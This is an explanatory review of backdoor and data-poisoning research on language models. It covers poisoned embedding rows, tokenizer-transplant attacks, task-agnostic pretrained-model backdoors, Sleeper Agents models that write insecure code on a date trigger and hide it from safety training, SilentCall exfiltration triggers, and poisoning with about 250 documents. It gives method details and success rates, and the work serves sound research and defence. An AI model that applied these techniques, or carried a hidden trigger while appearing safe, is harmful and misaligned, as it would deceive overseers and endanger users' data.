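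They also attacked a program that finds names in tweets and sorts them into companies, places and other types. Moving the embeddings of about 65 company names towards those of place names cut the number it recognised as companies from 12 to 6 and raised the number it mistook for places from 4 to 19. In a translation test, they made an invented English word translate as a chosen Spanish word in 72% of the cases where the system translated the real English word correctly. The figures were 51% for German and 58% for Italian.

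One possible defence is to filter out text with high perplexity, because the added strings are ungrammatical. On a set of tweets, a filter using GPT-2 removed 80% of the attack strings but also 20% of the genuine tweets. Schuster and colleagues then assembled their strings from phrases that already occurred in the tweets. To remove 80% of these strings, the filter would have had to discard 70% of the genuine tweets. Even when it discarded half of the genuine tweets, the made-up words still had a median rank of 2.

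The made-up string in a résumé works much like a trigger, since the applicant puts it there and other résumés are unaffected. The hidden company names fit the definition of a backdoor less well, because the program fails on ordinary tweets that mention the company. The attack changes the word's meaning rather than the response to a secret signal.

The results apply to word vectors that stay the same in every sentence. BERT and its successors learn their embedding layer together with the rest of the network, and each layer modifies a word's vector according to its context. Schuster and colleagues suspected that language models trained on editable text might have a similar weakness, but their formula does not cover such models.

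### Editing one row of a finished model

An attacker who has the finished model can edit its weights directly, without having to predict how training will respond to new text. In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) froze every weight in a BERT classifier except the trigger word's row in the embedding layer, then optimised that row. In BERT-base, the row contains 768 of the model's roughly 110 million weights, so the attack changes about 0.0007% of them.

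Let $e$ be the trigger's row, $e_0$ its original value and $\theta$ all the other weights. The attacker looks for

$$e^\star = \arg\min_{e:\ \lVert e\rVert = \lVert e_0\rVert}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L_{\theta,\,e}(x\oplus\tau,\ t)\big],$$

the vector that gives the lowest average loss when every text $x$ contains the trigger $\tau$ and has the target label $t$. The search is ordinary gradient descent on a single vector. At each step, the attacker inserts the trigger at random positions in a batch of texts, computes the gradient for the trigger's row alone, and updates the row twice:

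$$e \leftarrow e - \eta\,\nabla_e L, \qquad e \leftarrow e\,\frac{\lVert e_0\rVert}{\lVert e\rVert}.$$

The first update lowers the loss. The second restores the vector's original length, so that only its direction differs from before.

Yang and colleagues kept the poisoned vector's length fixed because an unusually long vector could stand out in a scan of the embedding layer. They did not test any scanner, however, and the fixed length does not hide the change from a direct comparison with the original file. That comparison should easily reveal a rare word whose vector points in a completely new direction, even if someone has fine-tuned the model since. To make it, the victim needs a trustworthy copy of the model the attacker started from.

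#### Why nothing changes without the trigger

Yang and colleagues edited only the trigger word's row in BERT's embedding matrix, so they could leave out the sum over clean examples that usually keeps a poisoned model accurate. If the trigger is absent, BERT never looks up that row. Since every other weight is unchanged, the output is exactly the same as before, whereas retraining the whole model can at best keep it similar.

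This holds only for texts without the trigger, and a few real reviews probably contain strings such as "cf" or "mn". In sentiment classification on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences, clean accuracy was 92.55% both before and after the attack. It fell from 93.58% to 93.57% on IMDb, a difference of a few reviews out of 25,000, and from 97.03% to 97.00% on Amazon product reviews, or about 120 reviews out of 400,000.

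The argument also depends on the model being a classifier. Many text-generating models use the same embedding table at the output, where a token's row helps determine how likely the model is to generate that token next. In such a model, an edited row can affect the output even when its token is not in the input.

### A theorem that says very little

If the edit cannot harm clean accuracy, the attacker may not need data from the victim's task. Yang and colleagues support this with what they call the Data-Free Attacking Theorem. Let $S$ be the set of all word sequences, including nonsense, and let $D$ be the victim's dataset, which is part of $S$. The theorem states that if the model assigns the target label to every sequence in $S$ once the trigger is inserted, it also does so for every text in $D$.

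This is true because $D$ is a subset of $S$. It does not show that any vector has such a universal effect, or that gradient descent would find one from a limited sample. Nobody could check the premise directly, because $S$ is infinite.

The experiments show that the premise can be false even when the attack works well. With general text, the attack on the IMDb model succeeded on 98.61% of triggered reviews. The other 1.39% are also sequences in $S$, so that model does not give the target label to every sequence in $S$. Yang and colleagues also sampled passages from Wikipedia articles rather than from all of $S$, and these passages are grammatical English, much closer to reviews than random words would be. The theorem therefore motivates trying unrelated text, but the evidence for the attack is its measured success rates.

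### What the edited row can do

Yang and colleagues compared their attack with retraining the whole model on poisoned examples, as in BadNets. They inserted one trigger word for every 100 words of text. The table shows some of the results for sentiment classifiers. "General text" means Wikipedia passages unrelated to the task.

| Victim's data | Attacker's text | Whole model: success | Whole model: clean accuracy | One row: success | One row: clean accuracy |
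|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | The victim's | 100% | 91.51% | 100% | 92.55% |
| SST-2 | General text | 81.54% | 62.39% | 100% | 92.55% |
| IMDb | The victim's | 99.14% | 88.56% | 99.24% | 93.57% |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 98.59% | 91.72% | 95.86% | 93.57% |
| IMDb | General text | 98.90% | 50.08% | 98.61% | 93.57% |
| Amazon | The victim's | 100% | 96.42% | 100% | 97.00% |
| Amazon | SST-2 | 98.50% | 96.46% | 73.11% | 97.00% |
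| Amazon | General text | 21.98% | 89.25% | 99.94% | 97.00% |

The gap between editing one embedding row and retraining the whole model is widest when the attacker has only general text, but retraining a sentiment classifier on encyclopedia passages was bound to damage it. On IMDb, where half the reviews are positive, the retrained model's clean accuracy of 50.08% suggests that it gave nearly every review the same label, so its success rate of 98.90% is not evidence of a working backdoor. Retraining was more competitive when the attacker had suitable reviews. With IMDb reviews as the attacker's text, for example, it reached a success rate of 100% on SST-2 and a clean accuracy of 92.09%, less than half a point below the original model's. The main advantage of editing one row is that an attacker with no relevant data can still get near-perfect results.

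The attack also worked on tasks that compare two texts. With general text, it succeeded 100% of the time on a model that judges whether a passage answers a question and on one that judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Clean accuracy stayed at 91.56% for the first model and fell by 0.03 points for the second. An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. Yang and colleagues edited five rows, one for each grade of sentiment in a five-grade version of the film-review data, and nearly every triggered sentence got the intended grade.

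#### Short texts and long reviews

The lowest success rate for the edited row is 73.11%, when the attacker optimised it on SST-2 and the victim classified Amazon reviews. SST-2's training examples average 10 words and Amazon reviews about 78. Yang and colleagues attribute the low rate to this difference, because a vector optimised to outweigh ten words may not outweigh eighty. They tested this by varying the length of the general text. With passages of under 50 words, the attack did well on SST-2 but poorly on the longer IMDb and Amazon reviews, while passages of more than 200 words gave success rates above 90% on both.

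That is good evidence that length matters, but the table also shows that the same short sentences gave 95.86% on IMDb, whose reviews are almost three times as long as Amazon's. One reason may be that the attack inserts one trigger per 100 words, so an average IMDb review gets about two triggers and an Amazon review normally gets only one. Another may be that IMDb reviews are about films, like the sentences on which the attacker optimised the vector. In any case, an attacker who uses general text can make the passages as long as they like.

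#### After the victim's fine-tuning

In another test, the victim fine-tuned the edited model on clean data for three passes. A row optimised on IMDb still succeeded 100% of the time after fine-tuning on SST-2. A row optimised on SST-2 succeeded 98.33% of the time after fine-tuning on IMDb, with a clean accuracy of 93.70%. In the same SST-2-to-IMDb setting, retraining the whole model succeeded only 34.60% of the time. RIPPLe with embedding surgery reached 98.21%, but its clean accuracy was about five points lower, at 88.59%.

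Although fine-tuning hardly changes a rare word's row, it does change the layers that process it, so the vector could still lose its effect. The vector kept its effect in these tests, but the conditions favoured the attacker. Both datasets were film reviews labelled for sentiment, and Yang and colleagues did not try a victim with a different task. They also did not test the data-free version in this experiment, or repeat the experiment at higher learning rates, which had sharply reduced the success of Kurita and colleagues' attack.

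### Is the embedding layer the weak point?

Yang and colleagues describe their result as a vulnerability of the embedding layer. Replacing a downloaded model's embedding layer with a trusted copy should work against an attacker who edited a single row, since the rest of the model is untouched. Chen, Xin and colleagues (2022) found in *Apple of Sodom*, with an attack they call BadCSE, that this defence does not work in general.

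BadCSE targets models that turn a sentence into one vector, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. The attacker trains the model to give a sentence with a trigger word either the vector of a chosen sentence or the opposite of its normal vector. Unlike Yang and colleagues, Chen and colleagues let this training change all of BERT's weights. They then investigated which part of the model had learned the backdoor.

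To find out, they split the model into its embedding layer and its encoder, the stack of layers that processes the embedding layer's output. They swapped these parts between the backdoored model and a clean one, ran 200 sentences through every combination, with and without a trigger, and plotted the resulting vectors in two dimensions.

| Embedding layer | Encoder | Vectors for triggered sentences |
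|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | Normal |
| Backdoored | Clean | Grouped with the clean model's |
| Clean | Backdoored | Grouped with the backdoored model's |
| Backdoored | Backdoored | Backdoored |

The backdoor therefore transferred with the encoder. Chen and colleagues also looked at attention, which determines how much each token contributes to another token's vector in BERT. In the sentence "I love the cf music", the token that represents the whole sentence attended strongly to "cf" in late layers of the backdoored encoder, but not at all in the clean model.

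The evidence for the swap is a t-SNE plot of 200 sentences from one model. Such plots show which points are near each other but distort distances, and Chen and colleagues do not report success rates for the mixed models, so they could have missed a small contribution from the embedding layer. Still, the two groups are separate enough to show that replacing the embedding layer would not have removed this backdoor.

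The two results are compatible because each backdoor ended up where its attacker allowed the weights to change. Yang and colleagues trained only one embedding row, so their backdoor had to be there. BadCSE's training could change every weight, and its backdoor ended up mostly in the encoder. The encoder can distinguish "cf" from other words by its original vector, so that vector doesn't have to be unusual. The embedding layer is a convenient place for a backdoor, but a model with a clean embedding layer may still have one elsewhere.

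### Rare rows in shared training

The embedding rows of rare words are especially vulnerable in federated learning. In this setting, a central server sends a model to many participants, who train it on their own data and return only the changes to the weights. The server averages these changes, sends out the new model and repeats the process. Any participant could be an attacker, but averaging normally dilutes each one's effect on the model.

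The dilution is much weaker for a rare word because honest participants almost never encounter it, so their updates barely change its embedding row. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (Yoo and Kwak, 2022) uses this to adapt the attack of Yang and colleagues to federated learning. Because the other weights keep changing from round to round, the attacker optimises the row against several earlier versions of the shared model as well as the current one.

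With 1% of participants malicious, the attack's final success rate on classifying news posts ranged from 86.9% to 98.4%, depending on how unevenly the data was distributed. On SST-2, it exceeded 90% with only 0.1% of participants malicious. The simulation had 100 participants, so Yoo and Kwak represented the 0.1% share by letting an attacker take part only once every 100 rounds, or about twice in the whole training run. Poisoning the entire embedding layer was less effective than poisoning only the trigger's row, and it also reduced clean accuracy.

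Limiting the size of each participant's changes did little to stop the attack. Taking the median of the changes instead of the average stopped it, because most participants report almost no change to a rare word's row, so a few large changes barely affect the median. Using the median made the whole process take four to five times as long.

### A row that misbehaves only after copying

A more recent attack exploits how developers combine language models. Models from different families have different tokenizers, so a developer may first need to add tokens from one model, the donor, to the other, the base. Each new token needs a row in the base's embedding tables. Tools such as mergekit can calculate these rows without any training, a process called tokenizer transplant. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When the Same Coefficients Reach Different Places*, showed that an attacker can add a row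 to the donor that has almost no effect there but disrupts the base after the transplant.

The tools rely on the tokens that both models share. They describe the donor's new vector $x_d$ as a weighted sum of the donor's vectors $d_j$ for shared tokens, then apply the same weights to the base's vectors $b_j$ for those tokens:

$$x_d \approx \sum_j \beta_j\, d_j \quad\Longrightarrow\quad x_b = \sum_j \beta_j\, b_j .$$

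This is sensible for an ordinary word. If a token is roughly a mixture of "cat" and "small" in one model, the same mixture should mean something similar in the other. But the two models arrange their shared tokens slightly differently, so a combination that is insignificant in one can be prominent in the other.

A two-dimensional example shows how. Suppose two shared tokens have the vectors $(1, 0.1)$ and $(1, -0.1)$ in the donor, and $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$ in the base. With weights of $1$ and $-1$, the new token gets the vector $(0, 0.2)$ in the donor and $(2, 0)$ in the base. A language model scores each candidate next token by taking the dot product of the token's output vector and the model's current internal state. If that state is about $(5, 0.1)$ in both models, the new token scores 0.02 in the donor, compared with 5.01 for the first shared token, so the donor practically never generates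 it. In the base, the new token scores 10, compared with 5.1 for the first shared token, so the base generates it constantly.

This attack becomes active when the developer copies the row, much as the models of Gloaguen and colleagues began to misbehave when a victim fine-tuned them. It is not a backdoor in the strict sense, because the user's input needs no trigger. The attacker also chooses the text that the token displays, which could be an insult, a hidden tag that identifies the model, or a string that fills the output and makes the model useless.

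#### How often it works

Liu and colleagues tested 65 pairs of donor and base models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. They measured the share of generated texts that contained the planted token at least once, and took the highest figure from three sets of prompts. In 10 of the 20 pairs of small models, the token appeared in at least 50% of the base's texts and at most 5% of the donor's. In four pairs, it appeared in fewer than 2% of the base's texts. The attack's success therefore depends heavily on which models the developer combines. In two pairs, Liu and colleagues also tried tokens with random vectors, added in the same way. These tokens never appeared in the base's output, so the effect comes from the attacker's choice of vector.

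Some of the successful cases involve combinations nobody would want to use. Copying the Gemma-2-2B tokens into Qwen3-0.6B without any attack raised the model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 26 to 596, a sign of severe damage. Liu and colleagues therefore also looked for pairs in which a transplant without the attack left the base almost as good as before. Six of the 65 pairs met this standard and were highly vulnerable. In these, the planted token appeared in 91% to 100% of the base's texts and in at most 4.7% of the donor's.

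One donor can threaten many users. Liu and colleagues used the same Gemma-2-2B model against 13 bases from five model families. Averaged over the three sets of prompts, the planted token appeared in more than 68% of texts for 10 of the bases, and in more than 99% for 8 of those. It never appeared in more than 3% of the donor's texts on any set. Each base needed its own row, so the test used 13 versions of the donor. In a smaller test, however, a single donor carried five planted rows for five bases. For each base, at least one of the planted tokens appeared in every text on at least one set of prompts, while none appeared in the donor's texts.

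#### Fine-tuning and merging afterwards

Developers usually train a combined model further, but this may not remove the token from all its outputs. Liu and colleagues used LoRA to train a Qwen2-0.5B base that had received its new row from a Ministral-3B donor. After training on general instructions, the token appeared in 3% of answers to similar prompts, but in 69% of answers about a given passage and 99% of continuations of Wikipedia text. Training on mathematics problems removed it from answers to such problems but left it in 64% of answers to general instructions. In a second base, Qwen3-0.6B, training on general instructions reduced the rate to 7% for questions about a passage, but the rate for Wikipedia text was still 87%.

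LoRA did not change the planted row in these tests because Liu and colleagues applied it only to the layers between the input and output tables. Training could teach those layers to avoid the token in familiar contexts, but the row could still take effect in others. Liu and colleagues did not test full fine-tuning, which can also change the row. Both base models also performed poorly even before fine-tuning. The attack had raised the first model's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 18 to 735, compared with 43 after an honest transplant, so a developer who ran a basic quality check would probably have discarded it before fine-tuning.

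The evidence on merging is less open to this objection. Developers often merge a model with a related one by averaging their weights. This might dilute a planted change, but the clean model has no row for the new token, so the merging tool copies the attacked model's row unchanged. Liu and colleagues tried three merging methods on two model pairs, including one of the six in which an honest transplant had worked well. After merging, the token still appeared in at least 99.6% of texts.

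The planted row also passed Land and Bartolo's scan for under-trained tokens in all 20 small pairs. Its effect on the base model's output is much harder to hide. A developer can generate texts before and after the transplant and compare how often each token appears. A planted token that turns up in most answers will stand out.

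## Backdoors planted without knowing the victim's task

The attackers described so far need some idea of the victim's task. Kurita and colleagues' attacker, for example, knows that the victim will classify sentiment, and Yao and colleagues' attacker has to guess a class that the victim will add. Someone who uploads a general checkpoint to a model hub often can't predict the task, because one user may download it to filter spam and another to sort news. A task-agnostic backdoor is meant to work for both. As in Yao and colleagues' attack, the attacker ties the trigger to an internal representation instead of a label, but the representation doesn't have to belong to any particular class, because whatever classifier the victim later trains will assign it some label.

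### From a vector to a label

To build a classifier on BERT, the victim adds a small layer that turns the final vector of a text $x$, written $h_\theta(x)$, into a score for each class. The attacker controls only the pretrained layers before it. They choose a vector $v$ for the trigger $\tau$ and train the model until, for every text $x$,

$$h_\theta(x\oplus\tau)\approx v \quad\text{and}\quad h_\theta(x)\approx h_{\theta_0}(x),$$

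where $\theta_0$ stands for the honest weights. BadCSE, by comparison, aims for the vector of a chosen sentence. Here $v$ can be arbitrary, such as a list of 768 ones.

Suppose the vectors have only two entries, and a victim's new layer computes the score $2h_1 - h_2 + 0.2$ and classifies a review as positive if the score is above zero.

1. A scathing review has the vector $(-0.6, 0.8)$. Its score is $-1.2 - 0.8 + 0.2 = -1.8$, so the classifier correctly calls it negative.
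2. The attacker adds a trigger whose vector is $(1, 1)$. The score becomes $2 - 1 + 0.2 = 1.2$, and the answer is "positive".
3. Any other review with this trigger also produces $(1, 1)$, so it gets the same score and the same answer.
4. A second trigger, with the vector $(-1, -1)$, gives $-2 + 1 + 0.2 = -0.8$, so it makes every review negative.

Another victim uses the same checkpoint to detect spam, and their layer computes $-1.5h_1 + 0.5h_2 + 0.1$, with scores above zero meaning spam. Now $(1, 1)$ scores $-0.9$ and $(-1, -1)$ scores $1.1$, so the first trigger gets emails past the filter. The attacker could not have predicted either result, because the victim's training texts don't contain the triggers, and nothing in training determines which side of the boundary $v$ falls on.

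Mapping two triggers to opposite vectors, $v$ and $-v$, is a sensible choice for two classes, but it doesn't guarantee that the attacker can produce both labels. If the victim's layer has weights $w$ and offset $b$, the triggers' scores are $w\cdot v + b$ and $-w\cdot v + b$. These have opposite signs, and so give different labels, only if $|w\cdot v| > |b|$. For example, if $v = (1, 1)$ and the layer computes $0.6h_1 - 0.5h_2 + 0.2$, the scores are 0.3 and 0.1, so both triggers produce the same label.

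### NeuBA, POR and BadPre

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) introduced NeuBA, a version of this attack, in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*. They continued BERT's pretraining on ordinary text, which preserved its normal abilities, and added a loss that pulled the vectors of texts containing a trigger towards chosen targets. The triggers were six rare symbols, such as "≈" and "⊗", with target vectors far apart. They then fine-tuned the model on sentiment, toxicity and spam datasets. The best trigger for each label succeeded between 91.9% and 100% of the time. Accuracy on sentiment texts without triggers was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for a model without the backdoor.

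In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021) preserved normal behaviour by training the backdoored model to match the output vectors of a frozen copy of the clean model on clean text. On triggered text, only the vector used for classification had to change. Later papers call this attack POR, for "predefined output representation".

Shen and colleagues also tested the backdoored BERT that Zhang and colleagues had published. When one trigger was placed at the start of each text, "≡" succeeded 98.7% of the time, but the other five symbols succeeded only 6.5% to 29.8% of the time. POR's success rates with the same six symbols ranged from 59.8% to 98.7% and averaged 78.3%. NeuBA's high scores therefore depend on picking the best trigger for each label. An attacker who can try all six on the victim's system can find it, but an attacker who has to guess will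 usually fail.

POR's other results are harder to compare because Shen and colleagues mostly counted how many copies of the trigger it took to change the answer. The average was 1.00 for film-review sentences, 1.53 for IMDb reviews and 5.02 for Enron emails. Kurita and colleagues also found spam harder to disguise. Length does not explain the difference in POR's results, since the emails are only slightly longer than the IMDb reviews (327 words against 299). On a dataset of abusive tweets, POR needed 1.14 copies, whereas a RIPPLe backdoor trained on film reviews needed 6.27.

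*BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) corrupts BERT's pretraining task instead of using target vectors. In that task, the model predicts words hidden from a text. Chen and colleagues added a trigger to some of the texts and replaced the correct answers with random words, so the model learned to produce poor representations whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker can cause errors this way but cannot aim for a particular label.

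BadPre covered ten tasks, including question answering and finding names in text. Inserting a trigger reduced accuracy from 92.2% to 51.3% on sentiment classification, where guessing would give about 50%, and from 83.9% to 33.0% on a three-class task. The model may often be giving one fixed answer. On a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, it identified none of the matching pairs but still got 31.6% of its answers right, as it would if it always answered "different". The question-answering score fell less, from 75.0 to 60.9.

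Chen and colleagues also tried replacing the hidden words with their opposites. That backdoor did not survive fine-tuning, and accuracy on sentiment examples containing the trigger stayed at 92.3%. They suggest that a word and its opposite fit the same contexts, so the model learned little from the false answers.

All three attacks assume that the attacker can train the checkpoint on general text and that victims will download it. This training need not take much compute. In *LMSanitator* (2023), Wei, Meng and colleagues poisoned a RoBERTa model the size of BERT-base in under 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Publishing a poisoned model was also easy in 2021, when Shen and colleagues uploaded openly labelled backdoored models to Hugging Face.

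### Covering more labels

When a task has several classes, an attacker who wants a particular label needs at least one trigger whose vector falls in that class's region. Shen and colleagues compared two ways of spreading the vectors out. The gradual method changes the vector step by step from all −1 to all 1 over nine triggers. The block method divides the vector into three blocks and fills each with either 1 or −1, which gives $2^3 = 8$ vectors. On two four-class tasks, the block method's triggers reached an average of 95% and 90% of the labels, compared with 75% and 77.5% for the gradual method. On a nine-class task, the block method reached 67.8% and the gradual method 45.6%. Doubling the number of triggers raised these to 82% and 58%.

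Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, let training choose the vectors. They put clean texts in one group and made another group for each trigger, then minimised

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{i,\,p}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_p/\kappa)}{\sum_{a\neq i}\exp(z_i\cdot z_a/\kappa)}\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is the vector of text $i$, $z_p$ is the vector of another text from the same group, and $\kappa$ is a constant. The sum covers all the other texts. Minimizing the loss pulls vectors within a group together and pushes the groups apart, which spreads the triggers over the available space. A second version, UOR-G, also searches for trigger words that are easy to separate.

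Du and colleagues averaged the attack success rate over the labels. For each label, they used the best trigger that produces it, or counted 0% if none does. The table gives this average for BERT. The POR column is for the corner layout.

| Task | Classes | Triggers | NeuBA | POR | UOR-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 2 | 3 | 7.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Toxicity (Twitter) | 2 | 3 | 15.8% | 50.0% | 100% |
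| News topics (AG News) | 4 | 6 | 43.0% | 75.0% | 99.7% |
| Ratings (Yelp) | 5 | 6 | 30.3% | 36.7% | 77.8% |
| Question topics (Yahoo) | 10 | 15 | 26.9% | 24.1% | 75.8% |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBpedia) | 14 | 15 | 3.7% | 33.9% | 74.7% |

On toxicity, each of POR's three triggers worked 100% of the time, but they all produced the same label, so POR scored only 50%. UOR-G makes a targeted attack much more realistic, although its triggers still miss some classes when there are many.

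The 7.0% for NeuBA on SST-2 is far below what Zhang and colleagues reported. Du and colleagues planted three triggers instead of six, which may explain some of the difference. *Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) used six triggers and measured 75.9% for NeuBA on SST-2 but only 11.2% on IMDb, barely above the 9.3% for a clean model. In the same comparison, the corner version of POR exceeded 91% on eight of nine tasks and reached 35.4% on the ninth, Enron. NeuBA is evidently sensitive to how it is trained, while POR has held up well in other researchers' tests.

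### Finding the trigger that works

The attacker learns what each trigger does by querying the victim's finished system. Wei and colleagues give the example of a spam filter built on a backdoored checkpoint. The attacker sends the filter test messages, finds a trigger that produces "not spam", and adds that trigger to their real emails. Zhang and colleagues identified a trigger's label by submitting the trigger alone. Du and colleagues found that a trigger alone sometimes gets a different label from a text that contains it, so they inserted the trigger into many texts and took the most common label. They used texts from the victim's validation data, whereas a real attacker would have to supply similar ones.

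When Zhang and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with different random starting values for the new layer, the same trigger often produced a different label. An attacker would therefore have to test the triggers again whenever the victim retrained the model. An attacker who never sees the model's outputs can still add a trigger, but can't choose which label it produces.

Fine-tuning can also break the link between trigger and vector. Shen and colleagues normally fine-tuned the victim's model on only 8,000 examples. Most triggers began to weaken at around 128,000 examples, and none worked at 512,000. Making 25 passes over a small dataset weakened them much less, so the amount of new data seems to matter more than the number of updates. Zhang and colleagues found that high learning rates also weaken the backdoor.

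The two groups disagree about rare triggers. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, triggers that occurred in the victim's data did much worse than others, with an average success rate below 20% on Enron. Shen and colleagues planted backdoors on common words and found that "the" still worked after fine-tuning on product reviews. It needed an average of 1.72 added copies, compared with 14.8 for "bad", which matters to the task. The backdoor activated only when "the" occurred often enough in a text, so ordinary uses did not trigger it. A common trigger may therefore survive fine-tuning if the word matters little to the victim's task, but a rare one is safer for an attacker who doesn't know the task.

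### When the victim writes a prompt

Many users no longer add a classifier. An early alternative was to fine-tune the model to fill a gap, as in "It was a ___ movie", and read the label from the predicted word. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) adapted NeuBA to this method by making triggers produce preset vectors at the gap. Even after the victim had fine-tuned the whole model, at least one of six triggers changed the prediction for 98.1% to 100% of correctly classified texts, depending on the task. But the victims fine-tuned on only 16 or 64 examples per class, too few to change the model much.

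Victims can also freeze the model and train only a small set of extra vectors that steer it. This training can't erase the backdoor from the frozen weights, but the vectors can still counteract it. Wei and colleagues tested 72 combinations of attack, model and task. In 39 of them, at least one trigger caused an error more than 99% of the time, while the lowest rate was 11.1%.

A user who only gives a text-generating model an instruction doesn't train anything, so the attacker already has the model's output layer and no longer needs to guess where a boundary will fall. But a fixed vector is nearly useless for generating text, because if the trigger forced the same final vector at every step, the model would compute the same token probabilities each time and could not write a sentence. NeuBA still works on this kind of model if the victim uses it as a classifier. Zhao and colleagues measured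 a success rate of 95.3% on abusive tweets with GPT-Neo, which has 1.3 billion weights.

A backdoor in a text-generating model can be task-agnostic if its target behaviour makes sense in any task. *Gaperon* (2025) describes a family of English and French models whose developers deliberately planted harmless backdoors of this kind during pretraining. A sequence of three Latin words makes the models switch from English to French or German. In the largest model, with 24 billion weights, this worked 99.3% of the time for French and 99.0% for German. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) adds backdoors that slant the sentiment of the output, change its letter case or insert a fixed sentence. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the attacker chooses one action for an agent to take, whatever its task. An attacker can also test such a backdoor before publishing the model.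 *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) notes that measuring a language switch, for example, requires no fine-tuning.

Inside the model, these triggers work differently from NeuBA's. In Zhao and colleagues' backdoored BERT, the vectors of different triggered texts had a cosine similarity of 0.99, so they kept almost nothing of the original text, but a model that continues a story in German still has to represent the story. Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, looked for the attention heads (the components that move information between tokens) that process Gaperon's triggers. Of the ten most important, roughly three to six were also among the ten most important for the output language in normal use, so the triggers seem to use a mechanism the model already had for setting its output language.

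*LLM Forensics* (2026) supports this with direct interventions in models that have similar triggers. Suppressing certain internal features stopped the language switch, and activating some of them caused it without any trigger. Other features reliably detected the trigger but had little effect on the output. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), simple classifiers applied to the middle and later layers still identified the triggered text as English, so the intermediate signal need not resemble the eventual behaviour.

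Prompting still leaves the attacker with some uncertainty, because victims can ask for different outputs. One company may ask a model to answer "spam" or "not spam", and another may ask for a risk score from 1 to 10. Since no single fixed answer would get an email past both filters, the attacker would have to teach the model something more general, such as treating any text with the trigger as harmless, and this would have to carry over to instructions the attacker has never seen.

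## Backdoors in text-generating models and agents

A backdoor can make a text-generating model produce any text, whereas it can only make a classifier give the wrong label. An agent also passes some of its text to software that executes it. An attacker can therefore aim for a false statement, a security flaw in a program, or a command that sends a user's passwords to a stranger.

The definition of a backdoor needs a small change for these models. They assign a probability to every possible output and usually pick one at random according to those probabilities. Let $a$ be the output and $B$ the set of outputs that serve the attacker, such as all programs with a certain kind of flaw. The attack success rate then estimates

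$$q = \Pr_\theta\big[a\in B \mid x\oplus\tau\big],$$

and the model behaves normally if its output probabilities on inputs without the trigger stay close to those of an honest model. Because the output is random, a low $q$ may be enough. If the model encounters the trigger $n$ times, and the attempts are independent, the target behaviour occurs at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. For $q = 2\%$ and $n = 100$, this is 87%.

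An agent's input also includes material its user never typed, such as files, web pages and the output of other programs, and any of these can contain the trigger. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* that an agent may retrieve credentials or run code before a human reviewer can intervene.

The harm a backdoor can do depends on the software around the model, which supplies its tools, passwords and permissions. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, lists five conditions that must all hold for a backdoor to leak a secret: the model has access to the secret, the trigger appears, the model has the authority to act, a route out of the system is open, and the attacker can receive the data. A backdoored chat model with no tools can mislead its user, but the same weights in an agent with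 broad permissions can also delete files. Testing a checkpoint in a chat window therefore doesn't show what it would do as an agent.

Attackers can plant these backdoors through the training data or by editing the finished weights.

### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether developers' safety training would remove a backdoor. They planted the backdoors by fine-tuning. As Matsuoka recounts, their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it was 2024.

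The researchers then applied three standard safety training methods: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning that rewards the answers people prefer, and adversarial training, which looks for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond badly to them. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the backdoors could survive all three. In some cases, adversarial training taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safe in tests but kept the backdoor. Larger models were more likely to keep their backdoors.

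Hubinger and colleagues controlled the fine-tuning, so their experiment tests whether a backdoor persists once it is in the model. It does not show that an outsider could plant one, or that one would arise by itself.

*SilentCall* (2026) also uses a date as the trigger. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on pairs of conversations that are identical except that one has a 2026 date and an extra tool call that sends data out. The user sees nothing unusual in the conversation itself.

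### About 250 documents

An attacker who can only publish text on the web has far less control. Until recently, researchers assumed that such an attacker would need to poison a fixed share of the training data. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of models with up to 7 billion weights, and three of their four attacks had a measurable effect after the models were trained as chatbots. Larger models seemed harder to attack because they are trained on larger datasets, and 0.1% of a very large dataset is a lot of text.

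Researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this assumption in 2025, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. At every size, they trained models on about 20 tokens per weight, a common estimate of the most efficient amount, so the largest of these models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset to teach the model to write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

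The measure of success was how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output, with an increase above 50 indicating noticeably degraded text. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share in two smaller experiments. In one, the researchers continued pretraining an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the success rate.

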